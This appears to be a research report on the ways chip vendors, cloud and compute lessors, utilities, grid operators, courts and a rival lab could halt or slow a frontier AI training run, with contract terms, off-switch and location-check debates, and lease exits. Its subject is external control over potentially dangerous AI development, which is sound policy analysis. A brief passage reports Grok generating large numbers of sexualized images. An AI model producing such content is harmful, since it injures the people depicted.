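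A lab could also get its chips repaired without the vendor's help. Reuters reported in July 2025 that about a dozen small companies in Shenzhen were repairing Nvidia chips that US rules barred from China, and that one of them handled up to 500 a month. Nvidia gave these chips no official support.

A lab with a reasonable stock of spares could therefore probably keep a large cluster useful for a year or two without Nvidia, though the number of working chips would fall over time. Security might become a problem sooner. An isolated training cluster can run old software more safely than one that serves the public, but the lab still has to bring in data and let its researchers log in.

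### Remote off switches and location checks

Nvidia could stop a run immediately if it could disable chips remotely, but its post *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* states that its GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". David Reber Jr., the company's chief security officer, wrote the post in August 2025, when some US lawmakers wanted more control over exported chips and Chinese officials alleged that backdoors already existed, according to Slashdot's *Nvidia Rejects US Demand For Backdoors in AI Chips*.

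Nvidia had an obvious commercial reason to deny that its chips contain a secret off switch, since customers might avoid a chip that someone else could turn off. But such a switch is unlikely, because its discovery would badly damage sales. The business agreement includes a warranty that, to Nvidia's knowledge, its paid software contains no "disabling code" when the customer receives it. If the warranty proves false, the customer gets only a repair, a replacement or a refund.

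A vendor can still restrict chips through software. In 2021 Nvidia sold a gaming chip, the RTX 3060, whose driver and firmware detected Ethereum mining and cut mining speed by about half. Nvidia then accidentally released a test driver that removed the limit. Nvidia had designed this restriction before it sold the chips, but to restrict a working AI cluster, it would have to persuade the lab to install an update, and a careful lab tests updates on a few machines first.

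Nvidia has a tool, Fleet Intelligence, that can help locate chips. The company announced it in December 2025 to let customers monitor chips across their data centers (Newsroom America's *Media Monitor*, 2026). On November 30, 2026, Nvidia said it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use the tool, to help prevent smuggling (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*).

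Nvidia's location verification tool covers about 100,000 GPUs, and the company has not said when it will start requiring verification, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). The article also cites an estimate from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, that location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best.

One common method of locating a chip measures how long the chip takes to answer a computer at a known place. A signal in optical fiber travels 20 miles and back in about a third of a millisecond, so even small network delays make the estimate less precise. The method could often identify the country a chip is in but not the building, and it would not show whether the chip was training a model.

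Congress may soon require some form of location check. Lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and a House committee passed a revised version in March 2026. The bill would let the Commerce Department choose among methods including facility inspections, statements from companies, and signals from the chips themselves. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

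In November the Chip Security Act was one of three chip bills under consideration for the annual defense bill. On December 3 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signaled support for a group of chip measures (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Scott's approval was the last one lawmakers needed to attach three export bills to the defense bill. Those three probably include the Chip Security Act, but none had become law by December 5.

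The Chip Security Act would have little effect on Colossus or Abilene even if it passes. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the committee's version, which applies to chips that companies export or move within a foreign country. It could therefore affect an American lab's cluster abroad, such as OpenAI's Stargate site in Abu Dhabi. The Commerce Department would have up to a year to impose the requirement, which is meant to verify whether someone has diverted a chip. Requiring an off switch would take further legislation, or at least a much broader reading of this act.

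### Google's chips in other companies' buildings

Google used to keep nearly all its TPUs in its own data centers and rent out access to them. A customer who rents TPUs in Google's data centers depends on Google as both chip designer and cloud provider. AI XPV's leases to Anthropic separate those roles because the racks are in other companies' buildings.

| | Nvidia chips under a lab's control | TPUs in Google's cloud | TPUs leased from AI XPV |
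|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | The lab or a leasing company | Google | AI XPV |
| Maintains the core software | Nvidia | Google | Google |
| Controls logins | The lab or its contractor | Google | Probably Anthropic or its contractor |
| Repairs without the vendor | Possible, on a small scale | Not applicable | Very difficult |
| Vendor's fastest way to stop a run | Court order | Suspend the account | Court order, unless Google controls the management software |

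Google has published much of the software for running programs on TPUs, including JAX and the XLA compiler, under open-source licenses. Anthropic could keep using and changing that code without Google's consent. But the programs also need libtpu, a closed-source Google library that loads and runs them on the chips. If Google stopped updating libtpu, Anthropic could keep the installed version but would have trouble fixing faults in it.

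The companies have not published their agreement on management software, which could matter more than who owns the racks. Google already offers some of its cloud software for use in customers' own buildings, in one version that stays connected to Google and another that works without a connection. If Google managed Anthropic's racks through a permanent connection, it might still be able to lock users out. If Anthropic's staff ran everything locally, Google would be in much the same position as Nvidia.

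Google and Broadcom could also withhold parts, and Anthropic would find few substitutes. Nvidia has sold its chips to thousands of companies, so some used parts and independent repair skills are available, but TPUs have no comparable market. Google arranges recent TPUs in blocks of 64, and a failed chip can prevent its block from being fully used in a job until technicians replace the faulty tray. A stock of spare trays is therefore especially valuable to Anthropic.

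AI XPV's lenders have strong reason to prevent Google from withdrawing software, because the racks securing their loans would be nearly worthless without it. The lenders probably insisted that the right to use the software pass to any new tenant, which would also protect Anthropic.

Google would also risk its own stake in Anthropic and its rent guarantees. It could more safely favor its own models by giving Anthropic fewer next-generation chips.

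### The next cluster and the current run

Suppose Nvidia breaks off all dealings with a lab on January 1, 2027. The lab has just started a 90-day run on 100,000 chips and expects another 200,000 in the summer. If no court intervenes, losing chips at Meta's rate would slow the run by about a day or two, or perhaps three if technicians had to discard whole boards. The run would still finish in early April.

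Without Nvidia's chips, the lab wouldn't get its summer cluster. It could claim damages if Nvidia had broken a contract, but it would still need to find 200,000 chips elsewhere. Anthropic would be better prepared than SpaceX because it has software for several kinds of chips. But other vendors may not have the factory capacity for a large new order, and the lab's next model could easily be a year late.

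Something similar happened to the Chinese memory maker YMTC in October 2022, when its American equipment suppliers withdrew their engineers after new export rules. YMTC kept producing on the machines it had, but its expansion suffered.

Nvidia would need a strong reason to choose to do this to a lab. At Van Nieuwerburgh's prices, the IT equipment for 200,000 chips would cost about $13 billion, and much of that would go to Nvidia. Nvidia has also invested in Valor's chip fund and guaranteed part of OpenAI's Ohio campus, so it could lose money on those commitments as well as lose sales.

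## Electricity suppliers and grid operators

A large cluster could run for months without its chip vendor, but without its electricity supplier it would stop as soon as its batteries and generators ran out. The supplier therefore has almost as much physical control over a training run as a cloud provider has. But in much of the United States, the supplier is a regulated utility. State law gives it the exclusive right to sell electricity in its area and, in return, requires it to serve the customers there.

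### What a large customer signs

A data center's connection agreement sets how much power the site may draw, which lines and substations it needs, and who pays for them. The supply contract sets the price and normally includes a minimum payment, so the utility can recover its costs if the customer uses less power than promised. Utilities also ask large customers for collateral and for a right of curtailment, which lets the utility temporarily reduce the customer's supply.

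One public contract covers nearly all of the electricity arrangements for the site in Hawesville, Kentucky, that Anthropic is leasing from TeraWulf. TeraWulf (2026) attached the contract to an energy plan that it sent to the state in August. Anthropic is not a party to the contract, under which Kenergy, a local cooperative, will sell up to 482 megawatts to a TeraWulf subsidiary for at least 15 years. Big Rivers, the larger cooperative that supplies Kenergy, will buy the electricity in the market run by MISO, the grid operator for much of the central United States.

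| Term | What TeraWulf's subsidiary must do |
|---|---|
| Energy | Pay the market price, with no discount and no cap |
| Capacity (paying power plants to be available) | Prepay a full year's cost or provide security for it |
| Monthly bills | Provide collateral worth twice the highest estimated monthly bill |
| Minimum payment | Pay demand and transmission charges on 482 megawatts even if it uses less |
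| New equipment | Deposit the estimated cost before Big Rivers builds it |
| Curtailment | Accept cuts before most other customers in the worst emergencies |

TeraWulf expects a 3% school tax on its electricity purchases to raise about $7 million a year, which implies purchases of about $233 million a year, or $19 million a month. Collateral of twice the monthly amount would be nearly $40 million. This is a rough estimate, because the actual collateral will depend on the most expensive month and will exclude capacity, which has its own security.

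The fixed charges come to at least $26 million a year, plus capacity charges. TeraWulf's subsidiary can't ask to lower the 482 megawatts for six years, and must then give at least 18 months' notice. If Anthropic switched off its servers for three months over worries about a model, the fixed charges for that period would still be about $6.5 million, plus capacity charges. That is far less than the rent on a building full of chips, so this contract would put little pressure on Anthropic to resume.

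Texas regulators have proposed a rule under which a developer would get all of its remaining deposit back only after running at its contracted peak for five years, according to Mondaq. A long pause in operation could delay the refund.

### An unpaid electricity bill

Suppose TeraWulf's subsidiary doesn't pay for the electricity it uses in January 2029. The bill is due on February 20. If Kenergy sends a notice the next day, it can cut off the site ten days later, on March 3. By then the site will also have used all of February's electricity, which is why the cooperatives want two months of collateral.

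Kenergy would probably take the collateral first, which it can do on five days' notice. But if the unpaid bills grow larger than the collateral, Big Rivers can send an invoice every day and require payment by the next business day. If a payment is late, Kenergy can cut the power without further notice. No landlord or chip owner in the deals described so far can act that quickly over a missed payment.

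Anthropic could lose power in this way even if it had paid TeraWulf on time. Kenergy has to notify TeraWulf's subsidiary but not Anthropic. The cooperatives have agreed to sign customary agreements with lenders that finance the site, and such agreements often let a lender pay an overdue bill. Anthropic would want the same right. OpenAI avoids this problem at its planned site in Georgia, where it is contracting directly with the utility.

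If Kenergy wrongly cut the power, the contract would require it to compensate TeraWulf's subsidiary only for direct losses, not lost profits. The contract contains no commitments to Anthropic.

### The duty to serve

Kentucky law requires Kenergy and Big Rivers to provide electricity to customers in their territories, as TeraWulf notes in its plan. It also forbids a utility to put any customer at an unreasonable disadvantage, which lawyers often call undue discrimination. A utility may treat a data center differently only for reasons that concern the electricity service, such as different costs or risks. It can therefore demand far more collateral from a 482-megawatt customer than from a bakery.

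Several grounds for disconnection remain:

- The customer doesn't pay or doesn't maintain its collateral.
- The customer's equipment is dangerous, or someone has tampered with the meter.
- The customer becomes insolvent or breaks another important promise, which lets the cooperatives end the contract on ten days' notice.

A training run could also disturb the electricity supply, because thousands of chips start and pause together. Elon Musk has described power swings of 10 to 20 megawatts several times a second at Colossus. If a run at Hawesville disturbed other customers' supply, the cooperatives could correct the problem at TeraWulf's expense, and they could curtail the site if the wider system was at risk. The lab could usually smooth out the swings with batteries and continue training the same model.

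None of these grounds would let Kenergy cut off a lab because of what it was training. If Kenergy's directors decided that Anthropic's next model was dangerous and switched off the site, TeraWulf could ask the state's Public Service Commission to restore service, and Kenergy would have to defend a decision unrelated to electricity.

The commission has no obvious authority to judge a model either. Before the commission's public meeting on the Hawesville contract, Tongate explained in *PSC to hold public hearing on TeraWulf data center power agreement* that its role was to decide on the electricity agreement, although many residents had opinions about the AI data center itself. The commission approved the contract on August 21, 2026. Its order, in the Kentucky Public Service Commission's *Electronic Tariff Filing of Big Rivers Electric Corporation* (2026), requires the cooperatives to get approval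 for any amendment, so they would need it to add a clause on AI safety later.

The cooperatives supplying the electricity would know little about the training. TeraWulf's subsidiary must send Big Rivers an estimate of its electricity use for each hour of the following day, which might show when a large training run was starting. The cooperatives' staff have the right to visit the substation and meters, but not to enter the data center.

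A utility has more freedom to refuse or delay service before it connects a data center than after. It would have trouble openly citing an objection to a lab's models, but it can say that its lines are full or that a study will take another year, and the lab would find it hard to prove that the objection was the real reason.

### Federal rules on connecting large loads

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) oversees interstate transmission and wholesale electricity markets, while states mostly control sales to final customers. On June 18, 2026, FERC told regional grid operators to write their own policies for connecting data centers faster. Goldberg (2026) reports in *FERC Orders Revisions Of Data Center Grid Access Policies* that the US Department of Energy had wanted a single national rule. The law firm Linklaters notes that the orders cover six regions and that FERC may act on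 utilities elsewhere later.

FERC's reasoning resembles the states' duty to serve. In orders quoted by the American Action Forum, a policy institute, FERC wrote that large customers must be able to connect in a "timely, orderly, and non-discriminatory manner".

FERC applied that principle in October to PJM, the grid operator for a region that includes most of Ohio. PJM had planned to curtail power to large customers that didn't bring matching new power plants. FERC rejected most of the plan because the curtailment appeared discriminatory and intruded on the states' authority, as Howland (2026) reported in *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*. A grid operator that objected to one lab's model would have a much weaker case than PJM, which had a reliability reason for treating these customers differently.

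Five grid operators filed new proposals in November (Patel, 2026, *Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration*). PJM proposed studying large loads and new power plants together in a one-year review. The other operators focused on customers that can reduce their use or bring their own capacity, and on making costs clearer (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). These proposals could change how soon a lab gets power for its next cluster and how often it has to cut back its use.

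### Emergency cuts

A grid must keep supply and demand balanced at every moment. If supply falls short and voluntary reductions aren't enough, the grid operator orders utilities to disconnect some customers to keep the whole system from collapsing.

At Hawesville, customers that pay lower rates in return for accepting interruptions normally lose power first. In MISO's highest level of emergency, the cooperatives may then cut power to the data center before any of their remaining customers. The contract does not limit how many hours a year they may do so.

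Texas made a similar arrangement compulsory in 2025. Senate Bill 6 requires data centers and other large, non-critical customers on the state's main grid to accept power cuts when the operator, ERCOT, has to shed load, according to Utility Dive. The law firm Butler Snow says the requirement applies to customers that connect at transmission voltage after December 31, 2025. The first Stargate buildings at Abilene opened earlier, so they are probably exempt. The law also created a voluntary program for customers of 75 megawatts or more that can reduce their demand or switch to backup generators.

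A new data center that shares a connection with an existing power plant faces stricter terms. The Public Utility Commission of Texas decided the first such case in July 2026, as described in White & Case's *PUCT affirms curtailment authority over co-located data centers*. Crusoe, the developer of the Abilene campus, had proposed a 260-megawatt data center beside a 265.5-megawatt wind farm. The commission ruled that the data center must disconnect completely within 30 minutes of an emergency instruction, without compensation. ERCOT must give 60 minutes' warning when practicable.

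Crusoe argued that such fast shutdowns could damage servers and destroy data. The commission treated this as a commercial risk the developer had accepted in return for faster grid access.

Crusoe and its partners also objected that another data center at the same site already had to shut down. Together, the two would have to give up 525.5 megawatts, about twice what the wind farm can produce. The commission replied that if only one of them stopped, the other would use the wind farm's electricity and none of it would reach the grid.

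### Lost hours and a stopped program

Thirty minutes' warning of a power cut is usually enough to save a checkpoint, so the lab would lose little more than the hours without power. With no warning, it would also lose the work done since the last checkpoint, which might be an hour's worth or less.

Even frequent power cuts would do limited damage. The terms for Colossus in Memphis allow at most 96 hours of interruptions a year. If all of them fell within one 90-day training run, and the lab had no backup power, the run would finish about four days late, plus the time to restart. Ordinary faults and other overheads can delay a large run by nearly as much.

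If its power were partly cut, a lab would probably stop training before it stopped serving customers, who would notice immediately. But a grid operator would have to keep the power off for weeks to seriously harm a training program, and its emergency powers last only as long as the emergency. A long regional shortage could do that much harm at Hawesville, though only by accident.

On-site generation can keep a run going through a cut in grid power. It doesn't necessarily free a site from curtailment, as Crusoe found, because a power plant with a grid connection may have to send its electricity elsewhere. A grid operator can't curtail a data center that has its own plant and no grid connection. Such a data center depends instead on the turbines' owner, the gas supplier and the agency that issues the air permits. A private power supplier may have no duty to serve the lab, so the lab relies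 on its contract for protection.

### How Memphis got its power

xAI built Colossus faster than the local grid could serve it. Memphis Light, Gas and Water (MLGW), the city's utility, buys its electricity from the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal power company whose board must approve any supply above 100 megawatts. According to Measured AI's *xAI's Colossus Cluster*, the board approved 150 megawatts in November 2024, and the power reached the site in May 2025, long after the cluster had started running. The board approved up to 150 megawatts more in February 2026.

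xAI used portable gas turbines in the meantime. The Southern Environmental Law Center, a nonprofit legal group, counted about 35 of them from the air in March 2025, most without permits, and demanded an order to stop them. xAI began removing the temporary turbines around May, as grid power arrived. It now has a permit for 15 turbines with pollution controls, which can produce about 247 megawatts.

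TVA approved the grid supply on the condition that xAI reduce its demand by 50% to 80% when the grid is under stress. This might happen four or five times a year, for two to four hours each time, sometimes with as little as five minutes' notice. If xAI refuses, it faces financial penalties, and MLGW can ultimately stop supplying power.

Colossus can keep running through these cuts on batteries and gas turbines. The first site has more than 240 Tesla battery units, each holding about 3.9 megawatt-hours, so together they could replace the original 150 megawatts for about six hours.

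Colossus II barely uses the Memphis grid. MLGW supplies it with about half a megawatt, and xAI never completed a request for more. Colossus II gets its electricity from gas turbines at a former Duke Energy power station in Southaven, Mississippi. xAI arranged to rent turbines from Stateline Power, its joint venture with Solaris. Stateline can supply up to about 900 megawatts under a seven-year contract.

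If SpaceX, xAI's parent, stopped paying, Stateline could probably reclaim its turbines, much as Valor could reclaim its chips. Solaris would have little reason to take them back while SpaceX kept paying rent. In April 2026, SpaceX agreed to buy about $2 billion of mobile turbines, which should make it less dependent on Solaris.

### The lawsuit over Southaven

In July 2025 Mississippi's environmental regulator told xAI that turbines on trailers were "mobile sources" and needed no air permit if each stayed for less than 12 months. In March 2026 the regulator issued a permit for a permanent plant with 41 turbines and about 1.2 gigawatts of capacity. While that plant was under construction, Colossus II ran on the temporary turbines, which numbered 59 by June.

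The NAACP, a civil rights organization, and its Mississippi conference sued xAI on April 14, 2026 (Jones, 2026, *xAI Citizen Suit Tests Clean Air Act Claims*). They argued that xAI had installed 27 gas turbines without the permits and pollution controls that federal law requires. They want the court to order pollution controls and impose penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation (Stan, 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*).

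If a court counted each turbine as one violation, the maximum penalty would be about $3.4 million a day. In the second quarter, SpaceX took in nearly $18 million a day from renting out computing power, so a fine alone probably wouldn't persuade it to close the plant.

The US Justice Department intervened in June to try to end the case. It argued that the suit threatened national security, partly because the military uses xAI's Grok model. On October 19 Judge Debra Brown let the government join the case but refused to let it dismiss the suit on its own authority, according to The Dispute Index's *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (2026).

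On October 30 the judge also rejected xAI's motion to dismiss. She ruled that the turbines were not mobile sources under the state's air-quality plan and that the court didn't have to follow the regulator's earlier advice. xAI had asked a federal appeals court to pause the case (Bot Mutiny, *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit*, 2026). Neither October ruling required xAI to switch off a turbine or decided whether it had broken the law.

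An order to shut down the temporary turbines would be far more serious than an emergency cut, because most of the chips they power could sit idle until the permanent plant was ready. The companies told the court that the sites powered by the turbines hold about 550,000 chips, and SpaceX has been training Grok 5 there.

A judge might well choose a milder remedy, such as pollution controls or a deadline. An expert for the NAACP estimated that 57 of the temporary turbines could emit about 5,300 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, compared with 423 tons for the whole permanent plant. Only 14 of the 57 had the main type of pollution-control equipment. SpaceX could therefore satisfy a court by cleaning up its power supply, without accepting any limits on what it trains.

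| Constraint on Colossus | Source | Effect by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Approval for grid power | TVA's board | xAI relied on turbines for months |
| Cuts when the grid is under stress | Terms of the grid supply | Batteries and turbines can cover them |
| Turbine rental | Contract with Stateline | Little while SpaceX pays |
| Air permits | Local and state regulators | Limits on the permanent turbines and their emissions |
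| Clean Air Act suit | The NAACP, through a federal court | The case continues, with no shutdown from the October rulings |

### Local bans

Residents have more influence over a data center before it is built. St. Charles, Missouri, adopted a one-year ban on new data centers in August 2025, after residents objected to a large project near the city's drinking-water wells. Counties in Georgia, Indiana and other states have also adopted bans or moratoriums. The usual concerns are water, noise, farmland and electricity bills.

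State officials can slow new projects too. In August 2026, Texas Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data center waiting for a grid connection, and ERCOT postponed the next phase of its connection studies until the audit was complete.

Residents spoke against TeraWulf's Hawesville data center at a July meeting of Kentucky's utility commission, but the commission approved the project's electricity contract less than a month later, according to WEKU's *KY utility regulator OKs electricity contract for TeraWulf’s Hancock County data center* (2026).

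Local bans normally apply to new construction, so they rarely affect a cluster that is already running. A developer blocked in one county can look for a site in the next, though this delays the project by some months. As more counties refuse, sites that already have permits and a large power connection become harder to replace, and their owners can demand more from the labs that need them.

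## When one lab rents computing power from another

xAI built Colossus so that it would not have to wait for a cloud provider. In May 2026 its new parent, SpaceX, became a cloud provider itself by renting part of the cluster to Anthropic, whose Claude models compete with SpaceX's Grok. SpaceX runs the servers, so its staff could lock Anthropic out within minutes, just as Oracle's staff could lock OpenAI out at Abilene.

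Anthropic urgently needed more computing power. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that revenue and usage grew at an annualized rate of 80 times in the first quarter, against the 10 times the company had planned for, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026). SpaceX had spare machines because it had moved Grok's training to Colossus II. Anthropic rented all of the first Colossus site, with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips, and used it to raise customers' usage limits.

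The deal soon included part of Colossus II as well. SpaceX's *S-1/A*, its amended prospectus of June 2026, puts the total at about 325,000 chips. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a lower fee in May and June 2026 while SpaceX brought the capacity online. Anthropic keeps ownership of its models and data.

### A three-year price and a 180-day lease

Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) based its total on three years of monthly fees. Anthropic would pay that much only if neither company left early, and SpaceX had disclosed, in the same filing as the fee, that either could end the agreements on 90 days' notice.

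Elon Musk then described a much shorter deal. "This is a 180 day lease with 90 day notice mutual cancellation thereafter," he wrote on X on May 28, in a post quoted by Gizmodo. The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease* reported Musk as saying that SpaceX had asked for the short term and would give Anthropic a "reasonable off-ramp", but "might need it back at some point" if computing power became very scarce.

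The two accounts mostly fit together. The payments stop in May 2029 if nobody ends the deal sooner. SpaceX said in June, but not in its May filing, that neither side could give notice during the first three months. With the 90-day notice period added, the deal would last at least about 180 days.

Read literally, though, Musk's post puts the 90 days after the 180, which would guarantee Anthropic about nine months. The table counts from May 3, the signing date given in Cape Fear Advisors' *SpaceX, Adding It Up*.

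| Account | First day for notice | Earliest end |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceX's filing of May 20 | May 3, 2026 | August 1, 2026 |
| SpaceX's amended filing of June | August 3, 2026 | November 1, 2026 |
| Musk's post, read literally | October 30, 2026 | January 28, 2027 |

Musk probably meant the second row and worded it loosely. But he also wrote that the companies might renew the deal, with or without a change in price, or let it end, according to Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term*. That sounds like a lease with a fixed end date. Under the prospectus, the deal instead continues at the agreed price until somebody gives notice, although SpaceX could threaten to give notice to get a higher price.

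### A bigger deal with a later exit

The companies changed the terms several times over the next five months. By late September, Anthropic's maximum payment had reached $84.5 billion, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除* (2026), which relays a Reuters report. In its October prospectus, Anthropic put the maximum at $120.5 billion, over terms that run into 2029. It expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, in December 2026.

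Anthropic also got more protection. Neither company can cancel the first agreement before January 2027 or the second before March 2027, according to the prospectus cited in *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). After that, either can leave on 90 days' notice. If either gave notice at the first opportunity, the first agreement could end around the beginning of April and the second around the end of May. Anthropic would then pay less than $18.6 billion from December onward, about 15% of the maximum.

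SpaceX now relies heavily on this income. Anthropic provided 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter, or about $5.0 billion, and overtook the US government as its largest customer, according to *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue* (Stanciuc, 2026). SpaceX refers to Anthropic only as "Customer B" in its report, but Bloomberg identified it. At $3.1 billion a month, Anthropic would provide roughly 43% of SpaceX's revenue if Google also paid its full fee and the rest of the business stayed the same size.

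### Google's contract

Google signed a similar agreement with SpaceX on June 5. It will pay $920 million a month from October 2026 through June 2029 for about 110,000 Nvidia chips. That is about $8,400 per chip each month, more than twice what Anthropic agreed to pay in May. Google is probably getting newer chips, since Colossus 1 contains many older ones.

SpaceX had until September 30 to give Google access to 110,000 chips. If it was still short a month later, Google could "immediately terminate the agreement" or keep the chips it had and pay proportionately less, according to The Star's *SpaceX lands Google AI compute deal after Anthropic pact ahead of IPO* (2026). With 88,000 chips, for example, Google would have paid $736 million a month. Cape Fear Advisors inferred that SpaceX had not yet built this capacity when it signed, because a supplier with all the chips running would have charged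 the full price immediately.

The remedy protects Google's money but does not oblige SpaceX to find replacement chips. Google can tolerate that because it owns most of its computing power. A lab that had planned a training run on those chips would have to delay it or look for chips elsewhere.

Google seems to have stayed. In late November, Musk said Google wanted more of SpaceX's capacity (Kowalski, 2026, *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute*). Google's agreement also lets either side leave with 90 days' notice, but they can't give notice until after December 31, so the earliest it could end that way is April 1, 2027.

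### Musk's claim of a right to take the chips back

After the deal was announced in May, Musk also wrote that SpaceX reserved the right "to reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity", according to Fortune (2026). In the same post, quoted by Willison, he promised computing power to AI companies that were "taking the right steps". Shortly before, he had written that he had spent time with senior Anthropic staff and was impressed by their efforts to make Claude good for humanity.

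No other supplier to a frontier lab is known to have publicly made its service conditional on safety in this way. But the companies left the condition out of their announcement, and Euronews (2026) could not confirm that it was in the contract.

The public filings don't support this claim. SpaceX's summary of the agreements covers the price, the capacity, the 90-day exit and the ownership of data, but doesn't mention a right to take back computing power because of an AI's behavior. Anthropic's description of the exit terms doesn't mention one either. If SpaceX could take back such a large part of Anthropic's computing power at any time by alleging harm, Anthropic would have had good reason to warn investors about it.

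The contracts could still contain something similar. Most cloud agreements, including AWS's standard terms, forbid certain harmful uses, and Musk may have been describing an ordinary clause like that in grander language. Even during a period when neither side can cancel, a supplier can usually act on a serious breach.

Outsiders can't read Anthropic's agreements with SpaceX, partly because of the 90-day exit. In late May, Securities and Exchange Commission staff asked SpaceX whether it should file them publicly. A company normally has to file a contract on which its business is "substantially dependent". SpaceX replied that it was not dependent on the Anthropic agreements, because either side could leave on 90 days' notice "without adverse contractual consequences" and other customers would easily take the capacity. It never filed them. Its argument looks weaker now that one customer provides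 a third of its revenue.

Even if the contract used Musk's exact words, SpaceX would have trouble applying them to a training run. The condition concerns what an AI does, and an unfinished model may not have done anything outside the data center. Musk did not explain who would decide whether humanity had been harmed, how much harm would be enough, or whether Anthropic would have time to respond. SpaceX would be a poor judge because it competes with Anthropic. Its own record would also invite objections. Euronews reports that Grok generated at least 1.8 million sexualized images of women in nine days in early 2026, which led to investigations on three continents.

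### Leaving for any reason

The 90-day exit is much better documented, and SpaceX doesn't have to prove anything to use it.

| | 90-day exit | Right to reclaim after harm |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence for it | Both companies' filings | Musk's post |
| Reason required | None | An AI's harmful actions |
| Available from | January and March 2027 | Unknown |
| Time before the chips go back | 90 days | Unknown |
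| Useful against a rival | Yes | Only if SpaceX could make a case for harm |

Suppose that in February 2027 SpaceX decides that Anthropic's next model is too dangerous to train. It can give notice under the first agreement without persuading a judge that the danger is real. But it can also give notice because it wants the chips for Grok, has a better offer from Google, or wants to slow down a competitor. SpaceX doesn't have to explain its decision, so Anthropic might never learn the real reason.

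A right to cut off computing power for harmful behavior would be safer for Anthropic if it replaced the 90-day exit, because Anthropic would know what conduct to avoid and could challenge a false accusation in court. If it were added to the 90-day exit, it would help SpaceX mainly when 90 days was too long to wait, or before January, because SpaceX can't give ordinary notice until then.

Giving notice is also a slow way to stop a particular model. If SpaceX gave notice on February 1, Anthropic could use the chips until May 2, just long enough to finish a 90-day training run that began the day notice was given.

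SpaceX accepted a more expensive exit in its deal with another customer, Cursor, which makes AI coding software. In April 2026, SpaceX agreed to supply Cursor with computing power and obtained an option to buy the company. If SpaceX gave up the option, it would owe Cursor $10 billion, including an $8.5 billion fee under the computing agreement. SpaceX later signed an agreement to acquire Cursor. Anthropic has no known protection of this kind, so once the initial periods end, SpaceX's main cost of leaving is the lost rent.

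That cost depends on the market. SpaceX told the regulator that a shortage of computing power would make the chips easy to rent to someone else, and Google now reportedly wants more. The same shortage would make it hard for Anthropic to find replacements, so SpaceX's threat to leave is most believable when losing the chips would hurt Anthropic most. Even so, few customers could take over a contract worth $3.1 billion a month, and SpaceX would probably lose some income while it looked for new customers.

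### What 90 days would mean for Anthropic

SpaceX supplies much more of Anthropic's computing power than it did in May. Anthropic has not published how many chips the enlarged deal covers. If the price of each additional chip is between what Anthropic paid per chip in May and what Google pays, the deal covers between about 550,000 and 800,000 chips in total. At the full rate, Anthropic will pay SpaceX $9.3 billion a quarter, nearly as much as Anthropic's entire computing bill for the third quarter, which was $9.9 billion.

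SpaceX accounts for a smaller share of Anthropic's computing power than of its computing bill. Anthropic told investors that its short-term computing "currently costs significantly more" than comparable capacity under longer contracts. Cape Fear Advisors noticed that Anthropic's third-quarter bill for short-term computing almost exactly matches what SpaceX received from Customer B. Most of that capacity therefore probably came from SpaceX.

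Much of the computing power Anthropic rents from SpaceX probably serves users. The capacity in the original deal would go mainly to running Claude for subscribers, according to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*. Colossus 1 suits that work because its mix of chip generations, which makes training inefficient, matters much less for answering users' questions, as Tom's Hardware explains. Anthropic could train models more easily on its part of Colossus II, but it hasn't disclosed how it divides that newer capacity between training and serving users.

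Losing these chips could slow training even if no training run used them. Suppose SpaceX supplies 40% of Anthropic's computing power, and Anthropic uses 60% of its total to serve customers and 40% for training and other research. SpaceX gives notice, and within 90 days Anthropic finds new capacity equal to 10% of the old total, leaving it with 70% of what it had before.

| Anthropic's choice | Left for customers | Left for training and research |
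|---|---|---|
| Before the notice | 60% | 40% |
| Protect customers | 60% | 10% |
| Cut both equally | 42% | 28% |

If Anthropic kept computing power for its customers at the same level, it would have only a quarter of its former research capacity. If it cut computing power for research and customers by the same proportion, customers would face usage limits again, and a 90-day training run would take about 129 days if it slowed in proportion. The percentages used here are guesses, but Anthropic would face the same choice if they were different.

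The 90-day notice period is plenty of time for Anthropic to copy its models and data to another supplier. But Anthropic normally arranges capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so the notice would cover only part of the wait for new chips.

Anthropic will be most exposed to losing SpaceX's computing power in the first half of 2027. AMD has agreed to supply Anthropic with up to two gigawatts of capacity. The first gigawatt is due in those months, but the SpaceX agreements could end before all of it arrives. TeraWulf's Kentucky site won't begin to open until late 2027. As this new capacity comes online, Anthropic will have less need for SpaceX's expensive chips and may give notice itself, which would leave SpaceX 90 days to replace its largest customer.

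## Could any of these parties stop a dangerous training run?

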